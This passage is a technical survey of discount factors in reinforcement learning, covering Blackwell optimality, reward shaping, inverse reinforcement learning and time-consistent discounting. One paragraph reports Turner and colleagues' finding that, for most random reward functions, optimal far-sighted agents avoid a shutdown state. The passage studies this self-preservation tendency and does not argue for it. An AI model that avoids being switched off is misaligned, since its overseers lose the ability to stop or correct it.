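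Blackwell-optimal policies also have the highest long-run average reward per step, but other policies can have the same average. In the waiting choice, the agent receives one reward and then nothing forever, so both options average 0 per step, but only waiting is Blackwell optimal.

The definition does not cover γ = 1, and a move from 1 to a value just below it can change the set of optimal policies. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this for tasks that give a single reward for a correct answer. One policy answers in one step and is right with probability p, for a return of pγ. Two others are always right but take two steps, or three with probability q, for a return of (1−q)γ² + qγ³. Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.25 for one reliable policy and 0.75 for the other. At γ = 1, both reliable policies are optimal, with a return of 1. At any γ between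 about 0.83 and 1, only the faster of the two is optimal. Below 0.83, the one-step policy is optimal. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 thus saves time without reducing accuracy, while lowering it further to 0.8 makes the agent faster but less accurate.

### How close to 1 the threshold can be

The Blackwell discount factor can be extremely close to 1, so the optimal policy may still change as γ rises above a value such as 0.99. Turner and colleagues show this with a small environment. The agent can move to a state that gives a reward of 1 − ε at every step from then on, or take one more step to reach a state that gives 1 at every step. The returns are γ(1−ε)/(1−γ) and γ²/(1−γ), which are equal at γ = 1 − ε. The threshold is therefore 0.99 if the first state gives 0.99 per step, and 0.999 if it gives 0.999. In the second case, the extra 0.001 per step justifies one step of delay only if the agent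 looks about a thousand steps ahead.

Because ε can be arbitrarily small, the number of states alone does not limit how close the threshold can be to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a limit for the case where all rewards and probabilities are fractions of known size. They treat the crossing point as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1. Different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients must be at least a minimum distance apart, which depends on the polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients. The resulting bound is very weak. For the waiting choice, written with five states, it guarantees only that the threshold is at least about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁶ below 1, while the true gap is 0.206.

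*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves such guarantees considerably by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. Its results also cover two-player games. But some environments do have thresholds very near 1. When transitions are random, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) at the threshold can grow roughly as 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states, so three more states can double it. At 60 states, this is on the order of a million steps. Even when transitions are deterministic, the horizon can grow faster than any fixed power of n.

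An agent that only needs the best long-run average reward can manage with a lower γ. Allamigeon and colleagues cite an earlier result that an effective horizon of 8Wn³ steps is always enough in deterministic environments where all rewards are whole numbers between −W and W. For the five-state waiting choice, this is 2,000 steps, or γ = 0.9995. These bounds cover the worst case, and a particular environment may have a far lower threshold, as the waiting choice does. But without a calculation for the specific environment, nobody can assume that two values of γ near 1 call for the same behaviour.

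### Environments in which γ can matter

In some environments, no change of γ can affect the optimal policy, whatever the rewards. Turner and colleagues characterise them exactly for environments without chance in which rewards belong to states. Some reward function makes the optimal choice at a starting state s depend on γ if and only if the environment meets two conditions:

- From s the agent can move to a state a or a state b, and b leads in one step to a state c that a does not lead to in one step.
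- Either the agent cannot go directly from s to c, or a leads neither back to itself nor to b.

They sum this up as the case in which the agent can delay gratification. The waiting choice qualifies. State a pays 1 unit, b is the first step of waiting, and c is the second, which the agent can reach only through b. An environment in which the agent can stay where it is or move from any state to any other in one step does not qualify. There, the agent should go straight to the highest-reward state and remain there at every γ.

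The theorem guarantees only that some reward function is sensitive to γ, so an environment can meet both conditions and still have a particular reward function for which γ is irrelevant. Turner and colleagues also consider random reward functions, drawing each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. As γ approaches 1, the share of reward functions whose optimal policy would still change at a higher γ shrinks to zero. In many environments, though, no single γ below 1 is high enough to rule out further changes for every reward function.

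These results matter for safety because a higher γ can change whether an agent should avoid being switched off. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can end up staying in any of 11 states, one of which represents shutdown. For 10/11 of the random reward functions, the Blackwell-optimal policies avoid the shutdown state because the best place to stay is usually one of the other ten. At γ = 0, the agent considers only its next reward, and Turner and colleagues prove that there is no such general tendency. The 10/11 figure depends on drawing rewards at random. No designer does this, and Turner and colleagues do not claim otherwise, but they argue that designers need a specific reason to believe that their own reward function is an exception.

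### The same best policy with a different ordering

An option that is best at every γ can hide a change in the policy ordering. If the waiting choice had a third option that gave 3 units immediately, that option would always be best, because waiting can never return more than 2. Changing γ would then never change the optimal policy. The other two options would still change places at γ = 0.794, so waiting would come second at γ = 0.95 and last at γ = 0.7.

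Once the third option disappears, the agent with γ = 0.95 waits for the 2 units, and the agent with γ = 0.7 takes the 1 unit. Watching both agents choose the 3 units every time would not have revealed this difference. Options disappear when a designer forbids an action, a resource runs out or the agent moves to a new environment.

Checking the whole ordering therefore requires every crossing point, including those between policies that are never optimal. The ordering stops changing above the largest crossing point for any pair of policies. Grand-Clément and Petrik use this number as an upper limit on the Blackwell discount factor, which can be much lower. When the third option is available, the same option is best at every discount factor, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0, but the ordering last changes at 0.794.

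A reward function can also be designed so that γ has no effect on the best policy. In *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023) wanted simulated pedestrians to walk at the speed that uses the least energy over a journey. In their model, a person walking at v metres per second uses 2.23 + 1.26v² units of energy per second for each kilogram of body mass, so the most efficient speed is √(2.23/1.26), or about 1.33 metres per second. But if the reward is minus the energy used, discounting favours walking too slowly, because the extra energy this uses comes mainly at the end of the journey, where it is discounted most. With a typical γ of around 0.99, the optimal policy is to stand still.

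Kwiatkowski and colleagues add a reward for progress towards the goal and calculate how large it must be for the optimal speed not to depend on γ. The answer is 2√(2.23 × 1.26) per metre. For a pedestrian walking straight to the goal, the total reward per second is then

−2.23 − 1.26v² + 2√(2.23 × 1.26)v = −(√1.26 v − √2.23)².

This is 0 at the most efficient speed and negative at every other speed. The return from walking at 1.33 metres per second is therefore 0 at every γ, and any other constant speed gives a lower return. The same holds for hyperbolic discounting and any other discount function with positive weights.

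Even with this reward function, changing γ can change how inefficient speeds rank against each other. Suppose a pedestrian walks 10 metres at either 1 or 1.7 metres per second. The faster walk has a larger penalty per second (0.172 against 0.138) but takes about 6 seconds instead of 10. If γ is 0.95 per second, the faster walk has the higher return because its penalties stop sooner. If γ is 0.7 per second, the later penalties hardly count and the slower walk is better. The optimal speed is independent of γ by design, but a pedestrian that could not walk at that speed might still choose differently if γ changed.

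## Separating a changed discount factor from a changed reward function

Suppose an agent that used to wait for the 2 units in the waiting choice now takes the 1 unit instead. Its discount factor γ may have fallen from 0.95 to 0.7 while its rewards stayed the same, or γ may still be 0.95 and the reward for waiting may have dropped from 2 to 0.8. Both explanations predict the same choice, because the reward for waiting is three steps away and its discounted value is 0.69 in either case.

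Watching the agent make this choice thousands of times would not show which explanation is right. A Boltzmann-rational agent, which sometimes picks the worse option, would wait 42 per cent of the time under either explanation with its noise setting at 1. Someone with access to a program's training code can look up γ and the reward function. But a trained policy only maps situations to actions and need not contain either as a separate part, and people and animals have no such code.

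### Rewards that compensate for a new γ

The same ambiguity exists in much larger environments. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) prove that for any reward function R, any discount factor γ and any other discount factor γ′, there is a reward function R′ that makes the same policies optimal at γ′ as R does at γ. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the state, and values of γ and γ′ strictly between 0 and 1. The new reward function is

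R′(s) = V\*(s) − γ′ max E[V\*(s′)],

where V\*(s) is the best achievable return from state s under the original R and γ, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the available actions.

The construction works because the best return from a state equals the reward there plus the discounted best return expected from the next state, and only one set of values satisfies this equation in every state. The formula sets R′ so that the old values V\* satisfy the equation at γ′, so they are also the best achievable returns under R′ and γ′. When rewards depend only on the state, the best actions are those that lead to the highest expected V\*, so they stay the same when V\* does.

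In the waiting choice, the simplest way to compensate for a fall in γ from 0.95 to 0.7 is to raise the later reward from 2 to 5.0, which is 2 × (0.95/0.7)³. At γ = 0.7, 5 units three steps away are worth 1.71, the same as 2 units were worth to the original agent. Turner and colleagues' formula instead leaves the payoffs at 1 and 2 and adds rewards of 0.45, 0.475 and 0.5 on the three steps before the 2 units arrive. (It also adds 0.43 at the starting state, which the agent receives whatever it chooses.) The discounted total for waiting is again 1.71, so even someone who knows γ cannot work out a unique reward function from this one choice.

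A compensating reward function preserves the optimal policies but may change how the other policies rank. Suppose one policy makes a mistake that loses 1 unit immediately, and another makes a mistake that loses 2 units three steps later. At γ = 0.95 the later mistake is worse, with a discounted loss of 1.71. After compensation, the later loss is still twice the immediate one before discounting, but at γ′ = 0.7 it is only 0.69 times as large after discounting, so the immediate mistake is now worse. The compensated agent therefore has the original objective if that means having the same optimal policies, but it may not if that means ranking all policies the same way.

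### How the match fails at other delays

The agent with γ = 0.7 and a later reward of 5 units matches the original agent only at a delay of three steps. If the delay doubles to six steps and neither agent's rewards change, waiting is worth 2 × 0.95⁶ = 1.47 to the original agent, so it still waits. Waiting is worth only 5 × 0.7⁶ = 0.59 to the compensated agent, so it takes the 1 unit. The version with small rewards during the wait also stops matching the original agent if three steps without reward are added before the wait, because they reduce the value of waiting from 1.71 to 0.59.

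| Delay in steps | Value of waiting with γ = 0.95 and 2 units | Value of waiting with γ = 0.7 and 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 1.47 | 0.59 |
| 13 | 1.03 | 0.05 |

Taking the 1 unit is always worth 1, so both agents wait when the delay is at most four steps. If both always pick the better option, an observer who tests only those delays will see no difference between them. At delays of five to 13 steps, only the original agent waits.

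The later reward would have to be 12.5 instead of 5 to match the original agent at six steps. A reward that grew by about 36 per cent for each step of waiting would match it at every delay, because 0.95/0.7 is about 1.36. Comparing delays can therefore separate a change in γ from a change in reward only if the reward for an outcome does not depend on how long the agent waited for it. This assumption does not hold under Legg and Hutter's proposal to put all time preference into the rewards. Without it, comparing delays could not separate the two, however many were compared, because a suitable reward function would reproduce the effect of any γ.

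### Why shaping works at only one discount factor

Some changes to the rewards have no effect on what an agent should do, but which changes these are depends on γ. Potential-based shaping, which designers use to speed up learning, adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward at each step, where Φ assigns some number to every state. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards contribute

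(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

to its return. The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on down the line, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does, so the ordering of policies stays the same.

The terms cancel only if the designer and the agent use the same γ. If the designer builds the shaping term for γ₁ and the agent discounts by γ₂, the term splits into two parts:

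γ₁Φ(next state) − Φ(state) = [γ₂Φ(next state) − Φ(state)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(next state).

The term in square brackets is proper shaping for γ₂ and does not affect the ordering. The remaining term adds a reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(next state) at every step, which can change what is optimal.

For example, let Φ be −100 in the state the agent enters when it decides to wait, and 0 everywhere else. Shaping built for γ₁ = 0.95 then adds −95 to the reward for entering that state and +100 to the reward for leaving it one step later. An agent with γ = 0.95 values the later 100 at 95, so the two cancel and it waits as before. An agent with γ = 0.94 values the later 100 at only 94, so shaping reduces its value of waiting by 1, from 1.66 to 0.66. It therefore takes the 1 unit, although it would have waited without the shaping.

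A smaller difference in γ can have the same effect if Φ is larger in magnitude. At γ = 0.9499, a Φ of −10,000 also produces a loss of 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe a similar example with three states, where the agent can go to its destination directly or through an intermediate state. They use it to explain a more general difficulty in inferring rewards from behaviour.

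### Inferring rewards with the wrong discount factor

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy. An algorithm for this needs a behavioural model, which specifies how the agent turns rewards into actions and normally includes a value for γ. If that value is wrong, the algorithm may infer the wrong rewards to account for the agent's patience or impatience.

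Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that any error in γ, however small, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Shaping built for an agent's own γ does not change its behaviour. This is true of optimal agents, Boltzmann-rational agents and agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.
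- In at least one state, the choice of action affects what happens next.
- The true reward function could be any function at all.

The shaping example shows why. Suppose the observed agents have γ = 0.95 but the algorithm assumes 0.94. One agent has the original rewards of the waiting choice, and another has the version with −95 and +100 added. They behave identically, so the algorithm must infer the same rewards for both. But at γ = 0.94, waiting is optimal under one reward function and taking the 1 unit is optimal under the other, so using the inferred rewards at that value will be wrong for at least one agent. Using them at the true value of 0.95 does not solve the problem, because the algorithm cannot detect shaping built for its assumed value of 0.94, and such shaping can change what is optimal at 0.95.

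Even rewards inferred with the correct γ are not safe to use with a different one. The algorithm may have recovered the true reward function plus some shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged at the agent's own γ but can change it at another. An observer who infers a reward function from a patient agent therefore cannot rely on it to predict how an impatient agent with the same true rewards would act.

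In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate judged an inferred reward function by whether it had exactly the right optimal policies or exactly the right policy ordering. They expected that a nearly correct γ would usually give similar policies, but left the question for later work. In their 2024 paper, they measured the size of the error. Their distance measure removes differences between reward functions that do not affect the policy ordering, such as shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if two reward functions order all policies the same way and 1 if they order them in opposite ways. A reward function that gives all policies the same value has distance 0.5 from every reward function that does not.

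Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error in γ can produce a distance of 0.5 or more, so the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a reward function that rates all policies equally. An error in the assumed noise of a Boltzmann-rational agent is much less harmful, because it changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not the ordering of policies.

These worst-case results depend on allowing any reward function. In the example above, an error of 0.01 in γ mattered only because the shaping added rewards of −95 and +100 to a problem whose original rewards were 1 and 2. If Φ were limited to 10 in absolute value, the same error would leave an extra reward of at most 0.1 per step, too little to reverse the choice about whether to wait. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions can remove the problem. For example, if only one transition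 in the environment carries any reward, γ has no effect on which policies are optimal, so an error in γ does no harm. But anyone who imposes such a restriction needs reason to believe that the true reward function satisfies it.

### Results for other discount functions

In their paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate extend part of this analysis to agents with hyperbolic discounting, a limited planning horizon or any other discount function. They assume that every run ends after a limited number of steps and that the agent chooses actions with Boltzmann noise. The results hold whether the agent keeps to its first plan, replans at every step or plans around its own later choices.

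An observer may know the agent's discount function but want to use the inferred rewards with a different one. For example, someone might infer a person's rewards from choices made with hyperbolic discounting, then calculate what the person would choose with exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that this can fail in almost any environment if the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away. For every true reward function, there is then another that produces the same behaviour under the agent's own discount function but different behaviour under the new one. The environment only needs to contain one state whose probability the agent's actions can change.

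Two discount functions can agree at a delay of one step and differ at longer delays. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 both give a weight of 1/2 to a reward one step away, but give 1/3 and 1/4 respectively to a reward two steps away. Planning horizons of two and three steps both give full weight to the next step and differ only at the third. For such pairs, Skalse and Abate prove the weaker result that the failure occurs in at least one environment, provided that the environment has enough states for a run to reach the delay at which the weights differ.

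Neither result covers an observer who assumes the wrong discount function, such as one who treats a hyperbolic discounter as exponential. Skalse and Abate leave that case for future work. Even an observer who assumes the right discount function recovers a reward function that is reliable only when used with that discount function.

### The same problem in economics

Economists met this problem earlier, in "dynamic discrete choice" models, which they have applied to education, retirement and fertility. These models assume that people choose one of several options in each period, such as working or retiring, to maximise a discounted sum of payoffs, some of which the economist cannot observe. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) cites a 1994 result by John Rust that such models are generally not identified, meaning that even unlimited data on choices would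 be compatible with more than one version of the model.

Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) credit Charles Manski with noting in 1993 that economists cannot infer both the discount factor and the payoffs from choices unless they restrict what the payoffs can be. According to *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), researchers therefore usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value. The payoffs they estimate depend on that value, and they cannot tell from the data if it is wrong.

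One solution is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some factor affects future prospects but not present payoffs. Suppose two workers have the same job and pay, but one expects a larger pension. If the pension doesn't affect how much they enjoy their work now, a difference in how often they quit reflects the weight they give to the future. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that such restrictions generally narrow the discount factor to a finite number of possible values, once values near 1 are set aside.

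More than one value of γ can fit an agent's choices because the returns of two options can cross more than once as γ changes. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's example with three options, an agent that is indifferent between A and B could have a γ of either 0.25 or 0.5. A decision process with a known end can provide more information. Choices in the last period depend only on present payoffs because no future periods remain. If payoffs are the same in earlier periods, choices in the period before last then reveal the discount factor.

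Economic theory can also restrict the payoffs. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, show that assumptions about the shape of the payoff function lead to polynomial equations and inequalities in the discount factor. These can sometimes determine the discount factor even if the payoffs remain uncertain. Two of the assumptions they consider can be applied to the waiting choice:

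- Homogeneity, in its simplest form, means that doubling an amount doubles its payoff. The 2 units are then worth exactly twice as much as the 1 unit, so an agent that waits has a γ of at least 0.794 and an agent that takes the 1 unit has a γ of at most 0.794.
- Concavity means that each further unit adds no more than the one before. If receiving nothing has a payoff of 0, the 2 units are worth at most twice the 1 unit. An agent that waits still has a γ of at least 0.794, but one that takes the 1 unit could have any γ below 1, because the second unit might add almost nothing.

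Assuming either homogeneity or concavity rules out the compensating reward of 5 units. But both assumptions are about the agent's payoffs, and its behaviour in the waiting choice cannot confirm them.

### Observing one agent in several environments

Observing an agent in different environments provides information that repeated observations of one choice do not. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an experimenter who can freely change the transition rule and watch how the agent responds. They prove that the experimenter can recover the reward function as fully as theoretically possible, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. If only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one at each stage is close to the best strategy.

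*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a condition under which observing two agents with the same reward function, but a different γ or transition rule, determines that function up to an added constant. The agents receive a bonus for acting randomly, so the probabilities of their actions show how strongly they prefer one action to another. The rewards depend only on the state and action, and the observer knows each agent's γ and transition rule. Observing one agent determines the reward function up to a shaping term whose form depends on that agent's γ and transition rule. The second agent leaves a different set of possible shaping terms. The condition is that adding a constant is the only change to the reward function that fits both agents.

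A difference in γ therefore helps when the observer knows both values, because it lets them detect shaping that they could not detect at one value alone. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reduces the requirement to an easy test of a matrix's rank and shows that the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

Cao and colleagues' theorem also allows for the possibility that no reward function fits both agents. In that case, an observer who is sure of the transition rules and of how the agents choose can conclude that either the agents have different reward functions or the assumed discount factors are wrong. The same reasoning applies to one agent in two environments.

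Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with the noise setting at 1 can take a reward of 1 now or wait for a later reward. It waits 67 per cent of the time when the later reward is three steps away and 62 per cent of the time when it is six steps away, so waiting is worth about 1.71 at three steps and 1.47 at six. An observer who assumes γ = 0.7 would need a later reward of 5 to explain the first value and 12.5 to explain the second. Therefore, γ cannot be 0.7 if the later reward is the same at both delays.

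The two figures are also enough to calculate γ. If r is the later reward, then rγ³ = 1.71 and rγ⁶ = 1.47. Dividing the second equation by the first gives γ³ = 0.86, so γ = 0.95 and r = 2. More generally, the value of waiting d steps is rγᵈ, and its logarithm is

log r + d log γ.

This is a straight line when plotted against the delay. A change in the reward moves the whole line up or down, and a change in γ alters its slope. An observer can find out which has changed by measuring the line at two or more delays, before and after the change in behaviour. A third delay provides a check, because a constant γ and a fixed reward cannot produce a curve.

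The calculation is harder when the observer has to infer an unknown reward function over many states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share one reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. Assuming a shared reward function removes one source of ambiguity, but existing methods still have difficulty with the unknown discount factors.

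Preferring the simplest explanation is not a reliable substitute for varied observations. According to Skalse and Abate's overview of the field, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a method that learns a reward function and a behavioural model together from one set of data, favouring pairs that are simple overall, will favour some degenerate pairs that fail to capture what the agent wants.

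### Offering known rewards at varied delays

If the rewards are known, an observer only has to infer γ. If an agent waits three steps for a reward of 2 instead of taking a reward of 1 immediately, its γ must be at least 0.794. Varying the delay narrows the range. An agent that waits 13 steps for the larger reward but not 14 must have a γ between 0.948 and 0.952.

For larger environments, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues turn their search for crossing points into an algorithm that takes an agent's complete policy and finds every γ at which that policy is optimal. The algorithm compares the policy with those that differ from it in a single state, and keeps the crossing points at which the agent's policy is optimal. It then tests one γ between each neighbouring pair of these points, and one above the highest, to find the intervals where the policy is optimal.

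Observing one policy often leaves a wide range of possible discount factors. In an example with four states and two actions, the optimal policy changes at γ = 0.38 and γ = 0.91, so an observer who sees the policy that is optimal between these values learns only that γ lies in that interval.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues therefore also simulated agents whose environment changed 20 times, with new rewards and transition probabilities each time. The agents always used γ = 0.9 and adopted the optimal policy for each new environment. The algorithm calculated a range of possible discount factors for each policy and kept only the values common to all the ranges. With 10 states and 3 actions, and again with 100 states and 10 actions, the remaining values all equaled 0.90 when rounded to two decimal places. They ranged from 0.87 to 0.90 with 20 states and 5 actions, and from 0.87 to 0.91 with 50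 states and 7 actions.

In these idealised simulations, the observer saw the agent's action in every state and the agent never made a mistake. Allowing for mistakes can make the ranges of γ much wider. In the four-state example, one policy is optimal only for γ of 0.91 and above, but its return is within 10 per cent of the best for every γ from 0.09 up. If the agent might be 10 per cent short of optimal, an observer who sees this policy can rule out only values of γ below 0.09.

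The algorithm also depends on knowing the true rewards. A programmer can supply them for a simulated agent, but a researcher who offers a person or a language model different sums of money at different delays controls only the sums, not how much the respondent values them. Suppose a person has a γ of 0.95 per step but values 2 dollars only 1.5 times as much as 1 dollar. They would wait up to seven steps for the 2 dollars but refuse to wait eight. A researcher who assumes that 2 dollars are worth twice as much as 1 would conclude that γ is between 0.906 and 0.917, mistaking part of the person's attitude to money for impatience.

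## Testing whether an agent's discounting keeps its plans consistent over time

So far, the agent has made the waiting choice when the 1 unit became available. Suppose it instead learns in advance that it can have 1 unit at date 10 or 2 units at date 13. An agent with γ = 0.95 prefers the 2 units whenever it considers the choice, and an agent with γ = 0.7 always prefers the 1 unit, because each step closer multiplies both discounted values by the same factor, 1/γ, which leaves their order unchanged. With other discount functions, an agent can plan at date 1 to wait for the 2 units and then take the 1 unit at date 10, even though it has learned nothing new and nobody has changed its program.

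An agent is time-consistent if, when it reaches a situation, it chooses what it earlier planned to choose there. If an agent is not time-consistent, its ranking of the same future outcomes depends on when it ranks them, so its objective can change merely because time passes.

### Discount vectors and the proportionality theorem

*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), a journal version of their 2011 paper, allows an agent to discount differently at every age. At each age k, the agent has a discount vector, which lists the weight d(k, t) it gives to a reward at each date t from k onward. For example, an agent with discount factor γ = 0.95 has weights of 1, 0.95 and 0.9025 for dates 1, 2 and 3 at age 1, and weights of 1 and 0.95 for dates 2 and 3 at age 2.

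Lattimore and Hutter call a set of discount vectors time consistent if the same policies are optimal under all of them in every environment. They prove that this is true exactly when each later vector is a positive multiple of the first one over the dates that remain:

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every date t from k onwards.

The multiplier α(k) can vary with age but must be the same for all dates. For the agent with γ = 0.95, the weights for dates 2 and 3 both grow by a factor of 1/0.95 between ages 1 and 2, so the vectors are proportional.

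One direction of the proof uses the fact that multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged. Proportional weight vectors therefore give the same policy ordering, and so the same optimal policies, from any situation onwards.

For the other direction, Lattimore and Hutter construct a choice between two dated rewards. If the vectors at ages 1 and k are not proportional, there are two remaining dates whose relative weights differ between the vectors. Divide the later date's weight by the earlier date's weight in each vector, and let r be a number halfway between the two results. The agent can have r units at the earlier date or 1 unit at the later one. It prefers the r units whenever r is larger than the ratio of the weights. Since r is larger than one ratio and smaller than the other, the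 agent makes opposite choices at the two ages. (A separate step of the proof deals with weights of zero.)

For example, an agent might use the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + delay). At age 1, dates 10 and 13 are 9 and 12 steps away, so their weights are 1/10 and 1/13, and the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one is 0.77. At age 10, the weights are 1 and 1/4, and the ratio is 0.25. Any r between 0.25 and 0.77 produces a reversal. The waiting choice also produces one, because choosing between 1 unit and 2 units is equivalent to choosing between 0.5 units and 1 unit, which makes r = 0.5.

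The definition covers every environment, so consistent behaviour in one choice does not prove time consistency. In the waiting choice, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 waits for the 2 units however near the 1 unit is. But if the 2 units come six steps after the 1 unit instead of three, the same agent plans to wait while the 1 unit is more than one step away, then takes it once it is available.

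### Why only exponential discounting works when weights depend on delay alone

Most discount functions in use depend only on delay. The agent then has the same list of weights at every age, shifted along by one date each step. Let f(n) be the weight at a delay of n steps. For the vectors at ages 1 and 2 to be proportional, some number α must satisfy

f(0) = α f(1), f(1) = α f(2), f(2) = α f(3), …

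Each weight is therefore the previous weight divided by α. If f(0) = 1, then f(n) = γⁿ with γ = 1/α, which is exponential discounting.

The economist Robert Strotz found this result much earlier for continuous time. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considers a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period. The best plan makes a little extra consumption equally valuable at every date, after discounting. When the person plans again later, they discount from the new date. In general, the rest of the old plan is still best only if the discount function falls at a constant proportional rate. In Strotz's example, the person must give 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1957 as they did in 1956.

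Strotz also distinguished between two reasons for how much weight someone gives a future date. Champagne next September 26 may matter to them because of how far away the date is, or because it is their birthday. Only the weight that depends on distance changes as September approaches, and his result restricts only that weight.

Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, argues that later economists largely forgot the second kind and treated exponential discounting as the only consistent kind. Drouhin shows that a discount function is consistent whenever it is the product of one factor that depends only on the decision date and another that depends only on the consumption date, and credits this result to a 1976 paper by Burness. Lattimore and Hutter give the same condition. In one of Drouhin's examples, a person deciding at date t gives consumption at date s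 the weight t/s. This weight falls hyperbolically as s increases, but the person never reverses a plan, because moving to a later decision date multiplies all the weights by the same number.

### Constant discount functions with changing objectives

An agent that applies the weight 1/(1 + delay) throughout its life has the same discount function at every age. Its preference in the waiting choice nevertheless depends on how far away the 1 unit is:

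| Steps until the 1 unit | Value of the 1 unit | Value of the 2 units | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.154 | wait |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.222 | wait |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.286 | wait |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | indifferent |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | take the 1 unit |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | take the 1 unit |

While the 1 unit is more than two steps away, the agent plans to wait, but its ranking of the two outcomes reverses once the unit is closer than that. This reversal changes the agent's objective by the standard of policy ordering, even though its reward function and program stay the same.

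The opposite can also happen. Suppose an agent weights a reward at date t by 1/t², regardless of the agent's age. Lattimore and Hutter call weights of this form power discounting. If the agent meets the waiting choice at date t, it compares 1/t² for taking the 1 unit with 2/(t+3)² for waiting. Waiting is better once t exceeds 7.24, so the agent takes the 1 unit up to age 7 and waits from age 8.

This agent grows more patient with age. A researcher who estimated a constant γ from the relative weights of the two rewards would get 0.788 at age 7, 0.809 at age 8 and 0.96 at age 50. But its objective has not changed. At age 1 it already preferred 1 unit at date 5 to 2 units at date 8, and 2 units at date 23 to 1 unit at date 20, and it still has both preferences when those dates arrive. A change in an agent's measured patience is therefore not enough to show that its objective has changed, and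 the objective can change even if the discount function is constant.

A fall in γ from 0.95 to 0.7 during an agent's life can either keep its plans consistent over time or make them inconsistent. Suppose one agent discounts the whole future at 0.95 until date 10 and at 0.7 from then on. Another uses weights fixed from the start, which fall by 5 per cent per step up to date 10 and by 30 per cent per step after that. From date 10 onwards, the two agents make the same choices.

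Suppose both agents are asked before date 10 to choose between 1 unit at date 20 and 2 units at date 23. The first agent plans to wait for the 2 units, then abandons this plan at date 10. The second agent plans to take the 1 unit from the beginning. Only the first agent's objective has changed. Someone who observes only immediate choices after date 10 cannot tell the agents apart, but could do so by asking both of them about those choices before date 10.

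### Fixed lifetimes and moving horizons

A planning horizon can also be time consistent or inconsistent. An agent with a fixed lifetime gives equal weight to all rewards up to a certain date and ignores later ones. The weights of the remaining dates don't change as the agent gets older, so it is time consistent. Lattimore and Hutter mention two drawbacks: someone has to know the lifetime in advance, and it makes no sense to ask how the agent performs in the very long run.

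A planning horizon that moves with the agent can make the agent reverse its plans, because new dates keep coming within the horizon. While the 1 unit is between one and three steps away, an agent with a three-step horizon plans to take it, because the 2 units are still beyond the horizon. When the agent reaches the waiting choice, the 2 units are within the horizon, so it waits. This reversal favours waiting, whereas the hyperbolic discounter's reversal favours the immediate reward.

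Lattimore and Hutter give an example where a moving horizon has much worse consequences. An agent can take only one reward, which is worth 1/2 unit at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. If the agent counts only the current step and the next one, it skips the 1/2 because it plans to take the 2/3. At the second step it also counts the 3/4, so it skips the 2/3. It keeps postponing in this way forever and receives nothing.

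Agents with exponential discounting do stop. With γ = 0.95, the best time to stop is the fourth step, when the agent receives 4/5 of a unit. With γ = 0.7, the best time is the first step. A fixed-lifetime agent that counts only the first ten steps waits until the tenth and receives 10/11. None of these agents has a reason to change its plan along the way.

Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, so they have moving horizons. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because most strategic games do not offer rewards that keep growing the longer the player waits.

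### How much a small inconsistency can cost

An agent can have discount vectors that are almost proportional, for example because of rounding errors. Lattimore and Hutter measure the cost of inconsistency as regret, which is the return from the agent's best first plan minus the return from what it actually does. Both returns use the agent's first discount vector. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

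regret ≤ ε + Δ(1, 2) + Δ(2, 3) + … + Δ(T−1, T).

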